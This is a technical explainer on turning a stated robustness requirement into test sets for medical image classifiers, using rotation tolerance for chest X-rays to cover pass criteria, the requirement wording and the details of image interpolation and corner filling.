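# Deriving Robustness Test Sets from a Stated Requirement: Rotation Tolerance in Medical Image Classifiers

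## What a robustness requirement is and how a test set follows from it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a category for it. In medicine, the picture might be a chest X-ray and the categories "cancer" and "no cancer". Developers train the classifier on images whose correct category, or label, they already know, instead of writing rules by hand. Training adjusts the numbers inside the program so that its answers match the labels as closely as possible. In the standard notation, given in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the training set is a list of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an image written as pixel values and each y is its label. An unknown function f links images to labels, and training produces a function h that approximates f. The classifier's usefulness depends on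 how well h performs on images outside the training set.

A robustness requirement is a statement that a model must keep performing as required while its input varies within a named range. An example is "The classifier must tolerate image rotation of up to 15 degrees." Engineers can test whether a classifier meets this requirement by using software to rotate labeled images (the source images) to various angles within the range and working out the correct answer for each rotated copy. The copies and their expected answers make up a derived test set.

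### Why an ordinary test score is not enough

Most medical classifiers output a number, and the user chooses a threshold above which the number counts as a positive finding. X-Raydar, an openly available system for chest X-rays, gives a probability for each of 37 findings from a single frontal image. Two rates describe how well the resulting yes-or-no answers do:

- sensitivity = images with the disease that the classifier flags ÷ all images with the disease
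- specificity = images without the disease that the classifier clears ÷ all images without the disease

With a lower threshold, the classifier catches more cancers but raises more false alarms, so sensitivity goes up and specificity goes down. Accuracy, the share of all images classified correctly, does not show this trade-off.

Any such figure describes only the images it was measured on. The radiology news site AuntMinnie, in *Can open-source AI algorithms help clinical deployment?*, reported three scores for X-Raydar on significant clinical findings: 0.92 on a set labelled by software, 0.86 on a set with consensus labels and 0.84 on MIMIC-CXR, a public American collection. Each score is an area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model ranks a random image with the finding above a random image without it. These scores don't measure how the model handles an image tilted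 by 12 degrees. Ordinary test images mostly resemble ordinary training images, and most are upright. If 2 in every 100 test images are more than 10 degrees off upright and a classifier gets all of them wrong, its accuracy drops by at most 2 percentage points, which is easy to put down to chance.

### From hazard to requirement

The 15-degree requirement comes from AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method developed at the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes the method, and the 2025 article is the journal version. Teams use AMLAS to build the machine-learning part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a specific use in a specific setting. The method has six stages: scope, safety requirements,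 data, learning, verification and deployment. It has since been applied to a sepsis treatment adviser, a pedestrian braking system and a wildfire alert.

Deriving a robustness requirement starts with harm to a person. For chest X-rays, the harm from missed lung cancers is well documented. The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI deployment fundamentals*, a draft on deploying imaging AI in the National Health Service (NHS), traces its origin to a 2021 national safety investigation into these missed cancers. Safety engineers work out how the classifier could contribute to such an event, then write a requirement on the component that does not yet mention machine learning. How strict the requirement has to be depends on the setting. For a cancer screening system, Hawkins and colleagues point to where the system sits in the clinical pathway and how closely an independent clinician checks its output.

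The second stage turns that into measurable quantities, such as true positive counts, because a test cannot measure risk directly. Hawkins and colleagues require at least two kinds of requirement. Performance requirements set numerical targets for the output; for cancer screening, these would be true and false positive rates, chosen with reference to what human experts achieve on the same task. Robustness requirements cover inputs that differ from the training data but are still similar to it. To identify them, Hawkins and colleagues suggest listing the ways inputs can vary: differences between patients, outside influences such as the limits of the sensing equipment, and the technology's known failure modes.

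Paterson and colleagues work the chain through for a car's stop-sign detector. The table sets their version beside an illustrative one for chest X-rays.

| Link in the chain | Stop-sign detector of Paterson and colleagues | Chest X-ray classifier (illustrative wording) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The car misses a stop sign and enters the junction | A patient with lung cancer goes home without follow-up |
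| Safety requirement on the component | Detect and correctly locate a stop sign on the planned path in 95% of frames, once it is within 80 metres | Flag X-rays that show cancer, missing no more than current practice does |
| Performance requirement | Mean average precision (a combined score for detection and location) of at least 0.90 | Sensitivity and specificity at or above agreed thresholds |
| Robustness requirement | The same 0.90 across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs | The same thresholds for rotations up to 15 degrees |
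| Data requirement | Samples for each viable combination of those levels | Correctly labelled images at angles across the range |

In both columns, the robustness requirement is the performance requirement plus a range over which it must hold. Without a performance threshold, no test could check "robust to 15 degrees". The range also needs justification, and Paterson and colleagues leave it to domain experts to set one that covers what the system is likely to meet in use.

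Manufacturers do not necessarily work this way. Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, took two makers of health AI through AMLAS in three one-hour workshops each. Neither company explicitly passed system safety requirements down to the model. Both started from performance metrics and treated good metrics as a sign of safety. The maker of a mammogram reader dealt with robustness by keeping unreadable cases out of the tool. This is a legitimate safeguard, but it differs from tolerance because the software must still answer correctly when it accepts a tilted image. Two companies are a small sample, but NHS Digital also warns that high performance does not equal safe performance in its 2023 supplement to AMLAS, *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*. It gives the example of rare conditions,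 for which there may be very few images even when a model's overall score is excellent.

### Three data sets, and where rotation comes in

Hawkins and colleagues ask for three separate data sets. Developers train and tune the model on the development data. They compare candidate models on the internal test data, which they keep out of training. A model is tested on the verification data, which the developers must not have seen, only after they consider it fit for release.

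Verification data can differ a lot from the other two. Paterson and colleagues do not require it to be balanced or complete, and expect it to overrepresent difficult but realistic cases. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2021) also allows it to include items that serve one particular verification aim and would be out of place in training data. A few thousand deliberately tilted X-rays fit that description.

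Example 18 in the 2021 guidance describes a cancer classifier that accepts chest X-rays and has a safety requirement to be robust to image rotations of up to 15 degrees. Developers may rotate each collected image in 1-degree increments and give the copies the original's labels, "appropriately translated". The guidance uses examples only for clarification, and Hawkins and colleagues give no clinical reason for the 15-degree limit or the 1-degree increment, so neither figure should be treated as a recommendation.

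The example appears under data augmentation, which means adding samples derived from existing ones, or taken from a stand-in for the real system, when real samples are too hard to get. It therefore concerns training data as much as test data. Augmentation can build a property into a model as well as check for it, and the University of York's *2.3.1 Sufficiency of training data* also describes using it in training. Developers who train on tilted copies usually hope the model will handle tilt better.

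If a team rotates all its images before dividing them at random, the 7-degree copy of one patient's X-ray can end up in the development data and the 8-degree copy in the verification data. Because the two copies are nearly identical, a correct answer on the second may reflect memorization of that patient's X-ray more than tolerance of rotation. The team therefore has to divide the images by patient before rotating them.

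### The example with numbers

Suppose a verification team has 400 held-out chest X-rays with cancer, each 224 by 224 pixels. The team rotates each image about its centre to every whole-degree angle from 15 degrees anticlockwise to 15 degrees clockwise. That gives 31 angles, including 0, so the derived test set contains 400 × 31 = 12,400 images, made up of the 400 originals and 12,000 rotated copies. A rotation sweep is a test that runs the model on every source image at each angle in a list. Its step is the gap between neighbouring angles, here 1 degree.

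Only the 15-degree limit and the 1-degree step come from Hawkins and colleagues. The 400 images, the image size and the choice to rotate in both directions are illustrative. If "up to 15 degrees" meant rotation in one direction only, there would be 16 angles and 6,400 images.

All 400 source images show cancer, so this sweep measures only sensitivity. A classifier that labeled every image "cancer" would score 100% at all 31 angles. For much the same reason, Hawkins and colleagues caution against relying on a single measure. A team that also has a specificity threshold to meet needs a second sweep on images without cancer.

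### How this differs from new images and from attacks

A derived test set changes the angle of an X-ray while holding the patient and the disease fixed. If the classifier's answer flips between 0 and 9 degrees, the cause is the rotation or the software that performed it. A hospital could not make the same comparison by X-raying patients at every angle, because each patient would need 31 exposures. X-rays that really did come out tilted would be better evidence of how a classifier will perform in the clinic, but they are harder to use. They are a minority of images, they do not arrive at 1-degree intervals, and each needs its own diagnosis. They also differ in more than tilt. If a classifier does worse on them, the cause may be the angle, or it may be that the patients were frailer and harder to position.

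Any simulation simplifies the world, so simulated test data loses some realism. Hawkins and colleagues expect the people who use a simulation to show that its differences from reality do not matter for safety. For MRI scans altered to imitate different patient orientations, they suggest that an expert clinician review a random sample and confirm that the images remain credible. The same check would suit rotated X-rays.

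A sweep is also different from an adversarial attack, which searches for a change to the input, often one too slight for a person to notice, that makes the model go wrong. An attack uses the model's responses to guide the search, and it either finds a failing input or doesn't. In a sweep, the testers fix the angles before they see any answers, then measure the rate of correct answers over that list. The difference is in how the inputs are chosen, so an attack could also use rotation, by searching for the worst angle for each image.

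The units also differ. A rotation requirement is stated in degrees, which mean something to a radiographer, whereas research on attacks often measures a change by how far pixel values move. Hawkins and colleagues object to using that measure in mathematical proofs of robustness, because knowing that an answer holds while pixel values change by less than 0.06 gives a user little idea of how the system will behave in rain.

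### What the example leaves undecided

Paterson and colleagues list the precise definition of metrics for safety requirements as an open question for AMLAS. Example 18 illustrates this, because two teams could both follow it and arrive at different test sets and different verdicts. They would have to decide at least the following.

- What counts as tolerance. Sensitivity could stay above the threshold at each angle while the classifier misses different patients at different angles, and the word "robust" does not settle whether that is a pass.
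- How to rotate the images. A square grid of pixels turned by 7 degrees no longer lines up with itself, so software has to calculate new pixel values, and it has to put something in the corners that the rotation leaves empty.
- How the labels follow. "Cancer" stays "cancer" at any angle in the range. A box drawn around a tumour has to move with the picture.
- Which angles to use. A 1-degree step leaves 7.5 degrees untested, and Hawkins and colleagues want an argument for the levels whenever a team divides a continuous range into discrete ones.
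- How to score the results. The 12,400 answers come from 400 source images, so they carry far less independent information than 12,400 separate patients would.
- What to claim afterwards. The sweep turns finished pictures, whereas the patient in the X-ray room may have been leaning, or twisted away from the detector.

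## Making "robust to 15 degrees" precise enough to test

A verification team cannot test the requirement "The classifier must be robust to rotations up to 15 degrees" as it stands, because it leaves out most of what the test would measure. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) divide the missing information into "robustness of what", the performance that must stay stable, and "robustness to what", the changes it must withstand. They compare two studies of medical image classifiers. In one, researchers tested a kidney cancer classifier for tissue slides against adversarial attacks. In the other, researchers trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. A classifier could pass either of these robustness tests and still miss cancers on tilted X-rays.

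### What the sentence leaves out

The requirement does not specify an axis of rotation. Here, rotation means in-plane rotation, where the flat image is turned about its centre. It does not include twisting of the patient's body, which radiographers also call rotation.

The requirement does not name a direction either. The heart sits mostly on the left of the chest, so rotating a chest image clockwise and anticlockwise by the same angle does not produce mirror images. A classifier may be more accurate in one direction than the other, which is a reason to test both.

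The zero point, the orientation from which rotation is measured, is easier to overlook. If a stored X-ray already leans 4 degrees clockwise, turning it up to 15 degrees each way puts the chest anywhere from 11 degrees anticlockwise to 19 degrees clockwise of true upright. The team can define the range relative to the stored image, which is simple but lets the true range vary from patient to patient. Or it can define upright anatomically, for instance by the line of the spine, and measure the tilt of every source image first.

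Next comes the output. A cancer score that falls from 0.93 to 0.61 has changed a great deal, yet with a threshold of 0.50 the classifier flags the image both times. The draft international standard on statistical robustness tests from ISO/IEC (2025) separates these cases. It uses "stability" for an output that does not change at all and "sensitivity" for an output that may move within set bounds. (The second term has nothing to do with sensitivity in the medical sense.)

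The threshold can be a fixed level or a maximum drop, and a classifier can pass one and fail the other. If sensitivity falls from 0.96 upright to 0.91 at 15 degrees, the classifier meets a fixed level of 0.90 but exceeds a maximum drop of 0.03. A classifier that falls from 0.85 to 0.84 stays within the maximum drop but fails the fixed level. The fixed level matters more for a safety requirement, because a classifier with equally poor sensitivity at every angle passes the limit on the drop but still misses disease in too many patients.

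Last, the sentence leaves out how sure the team has to be. If the required sensitivity is 0.90, a score of exactly 360 out of 400 is weak evidence that the classifier meets it, because a classifier slightly below the requirement could easily get that score by luck.

### A complete requirement

Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, propose a template with a slot for most of these details. Conventional templates had no place for how often a learned component may fail, so they developed this one for a car that keeps itself centred in a highway lane. The slots, in order, are context, condition, metric, the word SHALL, relation, acceptance criteria, input number, probability of failure and confidence. The table splits one of their requirements for the car's perception system into these slots, next to an illustrative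 version for the chest X-ray classifier.

| Slot | Lane-keeping car | Chest X-ray classifier (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Context | All conditions in which the car is designed to operate | Frontal chest X-rays of adults with lung cancer |
| Condition | None stated | Software has turned the stored image about its centre by a whole number of degrees, from 15 anticlockwise to 15 clockwise |
| Metric | Error in the car's estimated sideways position | The classifier's cancer score |
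| Relation and acceptance criteria | No more than 0.66 metres | At or above the threshold in clinical use |
| Input number | Errors may not last longer than 143 consecutive frames | One image |
| Probability of failure | 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour | At most 0.10 at each angle |
| Confidence | Left to later work | 95% |

The requirement for the classifier is: "The probability that the classifier misses lung cancer on a single frontal chest X-ray of an adult with the disease SHALL be no higher than 0.10, at 95% confidence, at each whole-degree rotation from 15 anticlockwise to 15 clockwise. Software rotates the stored image about its centre, and a miss is a cancer score below the clinical threshold." A matching requirement for X-rays without cancer would limit false alarms.

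The two systems fail differently because they receive different numbers of images. The car's camera captures the same lane markings repeatedly, so the system can tolerate a bad frame if better ones follow. A patient may have only one X-ray, in which case no later image can correct a miss.

Shahbeigi and colleagues describe the confidence slot both as how often the condition must hold (always, or at least 90% of the time) and as the uncertainty in the requirement. A test plan has to separate the two, because how often the condition must hold is part of what the classifier must do, while the uncertainty concerns how much evidence the team must collect.

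Their example also shows how much judgement goes into a threshold. They start from a target for the whole car, a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour, and model how errors build up over 143 frames, which gives a required accuracy of at least 0.973 per frame. They then lower the requirement to 0.889, citing other safeguards in the design and offline validation results. This allows about four times as many errors. There may be good reasons for the change, but a reader who saw only the final requirement would not know about it. A hospital team that relaxes a calculated sensitivity should record both figures and the reason.

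### Three ways to pass

The phrase "at each angle" in the requirement above is a choice. To state the alternatives exactly, let c(i, θ) equal 1 if the classifier is correct on source image i rotated by θ degrees, and 0 otherwise. Let n be the number of source images and τ the required level.

- Per-angle criterion: A(θ) = [c(1, θ) + … + c(n, θ)] ÷ n, and A(θ) ≥ τ for every angle θ on the list. Performance must reach the threshold at each angle taken separately.
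- All-angles criterion: B = (number of images with c(i, θ) = 1 at every θ on the list) ÷ n, and B ≥ τ. An image counts as passed only if the classifier is right about it at every angle.
- Random-angle criterion: C = the sum over all θ of p(θ) × A(θ), and C ≥ τ. Here p(θ) is the probability that an X-ray arrives at angle θ, so C is the chance of a correct answer when the angle comes from that distribution.

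They can differ widely. For example, a classifier tested on 10 images with cancer at 5 angles might miss a different two at each angle.

| Angle | Images missed | Correct at this angle |
|---|---|---|
| −15° | 1 and 2 | 80% |
| −7.5° | 3 and 4 | 80% |
| 0° | 5 and 6 | 80% |
| 7.5° | 7 and 8 | 80% |
| 15° | 9 and 10 | 80% |

With a required level of 80%, the classifier passes the per-angle criterion. It also passes the random-angle criterion under any distribution of angles, because its accuracy is 80% at every angle. Under the all-angles criterion it scores 0%, because it misclassifies every image at some angle. If it instead missed images 1 and 2 at all five angles and classified the rest correctly, the per-angle figures would be the same, but the all-angles score would be 80%. Per-angle figures alone therefore don't show whether a classifier's misses depend on the tilt or whether it misses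 the same two cancers at every angle.

B cannot exceed the lowest A(θ) or fall below 1 minus the sum of the miss rates at all the angles. These limits are very wide for the sweep of 400 images at 31 angles. If the classifier misses 20 images at each angle, its sensitivity is 95% throughout. Its all-angles score would be 95% if it missed the same 20 patients every time, but 0% if the 620 misses were spread over all 400 patients.

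The random-angle criterion can hide a different problem, low sensitivity at a few angles. Suppose sensitivity is 95% at the 27 angles from −13 to 13 degrees and 70% at the four outermost ones. If all 31 angles are equally likely, C is about 92%. If only 1 X-ray in 100 is rotated to one of the outermost angles, C is nearly 95%. The classifier passes a 90% requirement in both cases, even though it misses 3 in 10 cancers at 14 and 15 degrees in either direction.

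The right criterion depends on what the hospital is worried about. The per-angle criterion suits a constant tilt. If the detector in one room always sits 12 degrees off, the sensitivity at 12 degrees applies to every patient in that room, and good results at other angles do not help them. The random-angle criterion suits planning, such as estimating how many cancers a department will miss in a year. It needs a measured distribution of tilts, and it assumes that tilt is unrelated to how hard the cancer is to see, which may be false if the frailest patients are the hardest to position.

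The all-angles criterion suits cases where the concern is the individual patient, because whether software finds someone's cancer should not depend on how the radiographer placed the detector. The criterion also matters when doctors compare X-rays taken months apart, because a new finding should reflect a change in the patient rather than a change in tilt. However, the criterion is strict, and B means little without the list of angles tested, because adding angles can lower B but never raise it. A team that tests every half degree may report a worse score than a team that tests every 5 degrees with the same classifier.

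### Staying correct and keeping the same answer

All three criteria compare the classifier's answers with the truth. A team could instead compare the answer on the rotated image with the answer on the original. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, define a requirement for each comparison:

- Correctness-preservation: performance on the changed images must be at least as good as performance on the originals.
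- Prediction-preservation: the classifier must keep its original answer on the changed images at least as often as it does on images with barely any change.

The team needs correct labels to test whether the classifier's answers are right after rotation. It doesn't need them to test whether the answers stay the same, so for that it could use thousands of X-rays that no radiologist has labelled. But a classifier that misses a cancer in the upright image and again at 15 degrees would pass this second test.

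Hu and colleagues give a small example with changes in brightness. The image classifier ResNet50 was right on one of three original photographs and two of six altered versions, the same proportion, so it met the correctness-preservation requirement. It kept its original answer on all three of the least altered versions but on only five of the full six, so it failed the requirement to preserve its answers. The example also shows a weakness of correctness-preservation, which a classifier can pass while being right only a third of the time. A cancer classifier would also have to meet a fixed minimum sensitivity.

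Correctness-preservation is close to the random-angle criterion, because Hu and colleagues draw the strength of each change from a distribution and average the results. They used a uniform distribution and acknowledge that real conditions may differ. Their prediction-preservation measure is also an average. A stricter version would require the classifier to give the same prediction at every angle for each patient, which resembles the all-angles criterion without the labels.

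### Where the limit comes from

Hu and colleagues mainly wanted to replace arbitrary limits with measured ones. Their principle is that a change too small to affect a human's decision should not affect the machine's either. They recruited about 2,000 people through the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk, showed them photographs for 200 milliseconds each, and asked whether each one contained a car. For each of eight kinds of change, they prepared 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, and five people judged each image. Nobody saw more than one version of the same photograph. The main experiment produced 80,000 answers.

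The researchers put different changes on one scale, using a measure of visual change that runs from 0 (no visible loss of quality) to 1. They then looked for the point at which people performed significantly worse than on the original images. People's accuracy held up to 0.84 for artificial frost and 0.77 for contrast. With contrast, however, they began to change their answers at only 0.28, so the limit depended heavily on whether the requirement was to stay accurate or to keep the same answers. The limit also depended on the images, and for frost it fell from 0.84 to 0.61 with a second collection of small, blurry pictures. None of the 13 classifiers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence.

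These limits do not carry over to rotation, which was not one of the eight changes (colour shifts, contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and random noise). The measure of visual change suits alterations that weaken the picture's signal or add noise to it, whereas rotation moves the picture and leaves it largely intact. Degrees already provide a scale for rotation, so that measure is unnecessary, but rotation needs its own reader study, with radiologists looking at chest X-rays.

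Such a study could reuse the random angles, the single version of each image per reader, and the search for the angle at which readers begin to err. The 200-millisecond limit would make less sense, since radiologists take longer than that and can turn an image upright on the screen. The statistics would also need to change. If the rotation limit is the first angle with a significant drop in accuracy, a smaller study gives a larger limit, because a drop must be larger to reach significance. With 20 readings per angle, a reader who is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer correct about 13% of the time, so a real fall to 80% could be missed. It would be safer to decide beforehand how large a drop is acceptable and recruit enough readers to rule out anything larger.

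A reader study shows how much tilt people can cope with, but a hospital could estimate how much the classifier will meet by measuring tilt in its own archive. Staff or software would mark the line of the spine on a few thousand X-rays and record its angle to the edge of the image. The limit could then be the angle that, say, 99.5% of images stay within. The archive may understate tilt if it lacks X-rays that radiographers rejected and repeated, or if it holds images that someone straightened before storing them. A limit from one hospital may also be too low for another that takes more X-rays at the bedside.

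A team could also use the largest tilt allowed by positioning standards, which specify how radiographers should line up the patient and the detector. This is the weakest basis of the three, because a robustness requirement is partly meant to cover cases where someone does not follow the standard.

The three sources could easily give different numbers. Suppose the standard allows 5 degrees, 99.5% of archived images lie within 12, and readers begin to err at 25. A limit of 15 would then be reasonable because it covers nearly every image the classifier will receive, with a small margin, and radiologists can still read images at that angle. If readers began to err at 10 degrees, it might be better to retake badly tilted X-rays than to require software to read them. ISO/IEC allow for this kind of solution, in which the system detects a disturbance and hands over to a person. The team would then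 have to test how well the software detects tilt.

The team should not base the limit on the classifier's own performance. If it finds that performance collapses at 16 degrees and then writes a requirement for 15, the classifier cannot fail the test. The same problem can arise when operating conditions are defined by their effect on the model. For example, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, suggest grading scratches on a car's camera lens as "low" if the AI can tolerate them and "high" if they impair detection. A requirement to cope with low-grade scratches is then met by definition. An angle in degrees avoids this problem, provided the team chooses the limit before it sees the results.

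### One requirement or two

AMLAS separates performance requirements from robustness requirements. In the lens paper, Shahbeigi and colleagues argue that the two are "inherently coupled" and that teams should not treat them separately. They would write a single performance requirement and attach the range of conditions in which it must hold, which they call a partial operational domain (POD). Together, the PODs must cover every condition in which the system will operate.

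This revision comes partly from an AMLAS author, since Hawkins also co-wrote both Shahbeigi papers. In the lane-keeping study, Shahbeigi and colleagues write the whole set of requirements as pairs, each containing a group of performance requirements and the PODs to which it applies. For chest X-rays, one pair might require a sensitivity of 0.92 within 5 degrees of upright, and another 0.90 from 5 to 15 degrees.

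With pairing, every range must have a performance level, and gaps are easier to see. If the pairs cover tilts up to 15 degrees and the hospital's X-rays go up to 20, someone has to explain what happens in between. The evidence that pairing works in practice is limited. The lens paper is a position paper that uses expert input only for illustration. The lane-keeping study derives numerical thresholds for a single POD and only outlines how to extend the method to others. The number of conditions also grows quickly. Shahbeigi and colleagues use six factors for a car camera, each with two or three states. These give 144 combinations, of which they keep 108 after removing those they consider inconsistent. Their table records one of the six factors, sensor misplacement, only as true or false, but a rotation requirement needs the angle.

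Keeping robustness separate from performance can also help, because a team that must fill in a separate list has to ask what could vary. A team that only adds a range to each performance target may stop at the obvious conditions. The ISO/IEC draft also distinguishes performance, which concerns typical conditions, from robustness, which concerns how performance changes when conditions become unusual, although both may rely on the same measurements.

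The choice of criterion affects how well pairing works. The per-angle and random-angle criteria are easy to write as pairs, because each is a performance figure for a stated set of angles. The all-angles criterion compares the classifier's answers on many rotated copies of the same X-ray, so no single angle can show that it holds. To write it as a pair, a team would have to change the metric from "correct on this image" to "correct on every rotated copy of this image". Prediction-preservation needs a similar change. The choice of criterion matters more than whether robustness has its own heading.

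### What the law asks for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Tamponi and colleagues point out that it gives no parameters, metrics or acceptability thresholds, so it doesn't specify a rotation angle. After a political agreement in May 2026 on amending the Act, the law firm Taylor Wessing concluded that the high-risk rules apply to AI-enabled medical devices. These rules will apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research timeline last updated in October 2026.

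The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. Manufacturers do not have to use them, but a system that conforms to them is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The European standards bodies missed deadlines for the standards in April and August 2025, and in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted special measures to have the main ones ready by the end of 2026. A year later, European Parliament Research counted one published harmonised standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

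Work on robustness has started slowly even within that programme. In May 2025, the project description in *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the German standards body DIN, put accuracy and robustness together in Part 2 of a planned standard, EN 18229. Robustness now has its own Part 5, a project that DIN dates from 4 August 2026. *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, also lists a draft on evaluating computer vision systems as in development in July 2026.

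The December 2025 ISO/IEC draft is more specific about procedure. Organisations must specify the type, variability and intensity of the disturbances a system has to withstand, and justify the thresholds in writing. They must set each threshold before the assessment. If they have not set it when the project starts, they may do so during development, taking the model's baseline performance into account, which leaves some room for the circular reasoning described above. Rotation appears in the draft only as an example of a change that should not alter the output, with no limit given in degrees.

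A general standard probably could not give one. A tissue slide has no natural upright, so a classifier for slides may need to handle a full turn, while 15 degrees might be more than a chest X-ray classifier needs. Tamponi and colleagues therefore want field-specific standards beneath the general ones, each listing the disturbances that matter in that field. They describe an opposing view from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, which favours a few general requirements and sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary. Even under Tamponi and colleagues' proposal, a standard for chest X-rays could sensibly fix only how to measure tilt and justify a limit, because the tilts themselves will differ between hospitals.

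Taylor (2026) reported in October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has made AI guidance one of its priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. A manufacturer preparing a rotation test now should therefore check for new guidance before submitting the results.

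## Producing the rotated images

To rotate an X-ray, software finds the point in the original image that corresponds to each new pixel and calculates the brightness at that point. It also fills the parts of the frame that the rotated image doesn't cover. These steps introduce blur and filled-in pixels, and a classifier may react to either even if it tolerates the rotation itself.

### Tracing each pixel back to the source

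Measure positions from the centre of the image, with x to the right and y upwards. An anticlockwise rotation by θ moves the point (x, y) to (x′, y′):

- x′ = x cos θ − y sin θ
- y′ = x sin θ + y cos θ

The four coefficients make up the rotation matrix. If software moved every source pixel forward with this formula and rounded to the nearest grid position, some positions in the new image would receive two pixels and others none, leaving a scatter of holes. It therefore works backwards. For each pixel of the new image, it applies the reverse rotation to find the matching point in the source:

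- x = x′ cos θ + y′ sin θ
- y = −x′ sin θ + y′ cos θ

Counting columns and rows from 0, the centre of a 224 by 224 image is at column 111.5, row 111.5. After the image is turned 7 degrees anticlockwise, the pixel in column 180, row 60 of the result is 68.5 to the right of the centre and 51.5 above it. With cos 7° = 0.9925 and sin 7° = 0.1219, the reverse rotation gives x = 74.27 and y = 42.77 from the centre, which is column 185.77, row 68.73 of the source.

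The source image has no pixel at that point, so interpolation computes a value from the four neighbouring pixels. Suppose their brightnesses are as follows.

| | Column 185 | Column 186 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 68 | 100 (weight 0.06) | 120 (weight 0.21) |
| Row 69 | 140 (weight 0.17) | 180 (weight 0.56) |

Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest pixel, so the new value is 180. Bilinear interpolation averages the four surrounding pixels, giving closer ones more weight. For example, the pixel in column 186, row 69 gets a weight of 0.77 × 0.73 = 0.56. The weighted average is 156.

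### How much the interpolation rule matters

Nearest-neighbour interpolation keeps the original brightness values but makes smooth edges jagged. Bilinear interpolation avoids the jagged edges but blurs the image, which softens fine lung texture. Its averaging also reduces noise, by about a third over a whole image rotated by 15 degrees if the noise in each pixel is independent.

At 0 degrees, every traced position falls exactly on a pixel, so the image doesn't blur. A sweep in 1-degree steps therefore compares sharp images at 0 degrees with blurred images at the other 30 angles. If sensitivity drops noticeably between 0 and 1 degree, the blur is a more likely cause than the tilt.

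In *A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping* (2022), Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues measured the effect of the interpolation rule on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They rotated the test photographs through the full circle in 1-degree steps, using nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic interpolation (which uses 16 neighbouring pixels). The table gives the share of photographs that a network classified correctly at every angle (the all-angles criterion).

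| Training of the network | Nearest-neighbour | Bilinear | Bicubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rotated images | 0.8% | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Random rotations, nearest-neighbour | 45.5% | 44.7% | 50.5% |
| Random rotations, all three rules | 37.0% | 48.1% | 49.5% |
| Hardest of 10 random rotations, bilinear | 37.0% | 50.2% | 49.7% |
| No random rotations, but software first turns each image to a standard orientation | 34.6% | 68.6% | 74.5% |

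In the last row, the same network scores 34.6% or 74.5% depending on a setting that many test reports would leave out. Averages over all angles moved less in some cases, such as the network in the second row, which averaged 80.5%, 76.0% and 79.5%. These photographs are only 32 pixels wide, so blurring across one pixel does far more damage than in a full-size X-ray. The rule can therefore change a verdict, but there is little evidence here of how large the effect would be for chest X-rays.

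### The empty corners

A square picture turned inside a square frame leaves four right-angled triangles empty, one in each corner. If the longest side of a triangle is h, its other sides are h cos θ and h sin θ. Each side of the frame is made up of one of each of these three lengths, so a frame with side L has h = L ÷ (1 + sin θ + cos θ). Subtracting the four triangles from the frame gives the share that original content still covers:

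2 ÷ (1 + sin θ + cos θ)

The rest of the frame is filled with invented pixels. They take up 0.9% of the frame at 1 degree, 4.0% at 5 degrees, 7.3% at 10 degrees and 10.1% at 15 degrees. In a 224 by 224 image rotated by 15 degrees, each of the four corner triangles measures about 97 by 26 pixels, and together they hold about 5,070 pixels. Rotation also moves an equal area of the original image out of the frame, and that area sometimes contains a lesion.

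The table compares five ways of dealing with the corners, with figures for a 224 by 224 image at 15 degrees.

| Method | What the software does | What could mislead a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Black fill | Paints the four triangles black | The triangles grow with the angle, and they may resemble the dark border outside the X-ray beam |
| Edge replication | Repeats the outermost pixels into the corners | Streaks, such as a bright band where a shoulder touches the border |
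| Reflection | Mirrors the picture at its border | Extra ribs, or a second copy of a nodule near the edge, which could raise the cancer score |
| Enlarged canvas | Extends the frame to 274 pixels a side so that nothing is cut off, then shrinks it to 224 | The chest appears at 82% of its size, and a third of the frame is filler |
| Cropping | Keeps the largest upright square without filler, 183 pixels a side, and enlarges it to 224 | The chest appears 22% larger, and a third of the picture is gone |

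Changing an image's scale is a problem for a cancer test because the size of a nodule matters to the diagnosis. *Compensating for Large In-Plane Rotations in Natural Images* (2016) avoids this by keeping only a central circle of each image, and *TSS* (2020), a method for proving robustness, does so by blackening everything outside the largest circle that fits in the frame. The black area covers 21% of the frame and is identical at every angle, including 0°, so it doesn't reveal the rotation. A team could instead crop every image, including the upright ones, to the same central 183 pixels. Either way, it has to measure sensitivity on the upright images again, since they now show less of the chest.

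Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, show how much the choice of filler can matter. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with random rotations and small shifts, using either black or mirrored filler, and tested each network with both. The network trained with black filler correctly classified 91.1% of randomly altered photographs with black filler and 87.7% with mirrored filler. It classified 59.9% of photographs correctly at every tested combination of angle and shift with black filler, but only 40.6% with mirrored filler. On this stricter test, the network trained with mirrored filler scored 41.5% with black filler and 54.0% with mirrored filler. Training with both fillers brought the two scores within about 4 points of each other.

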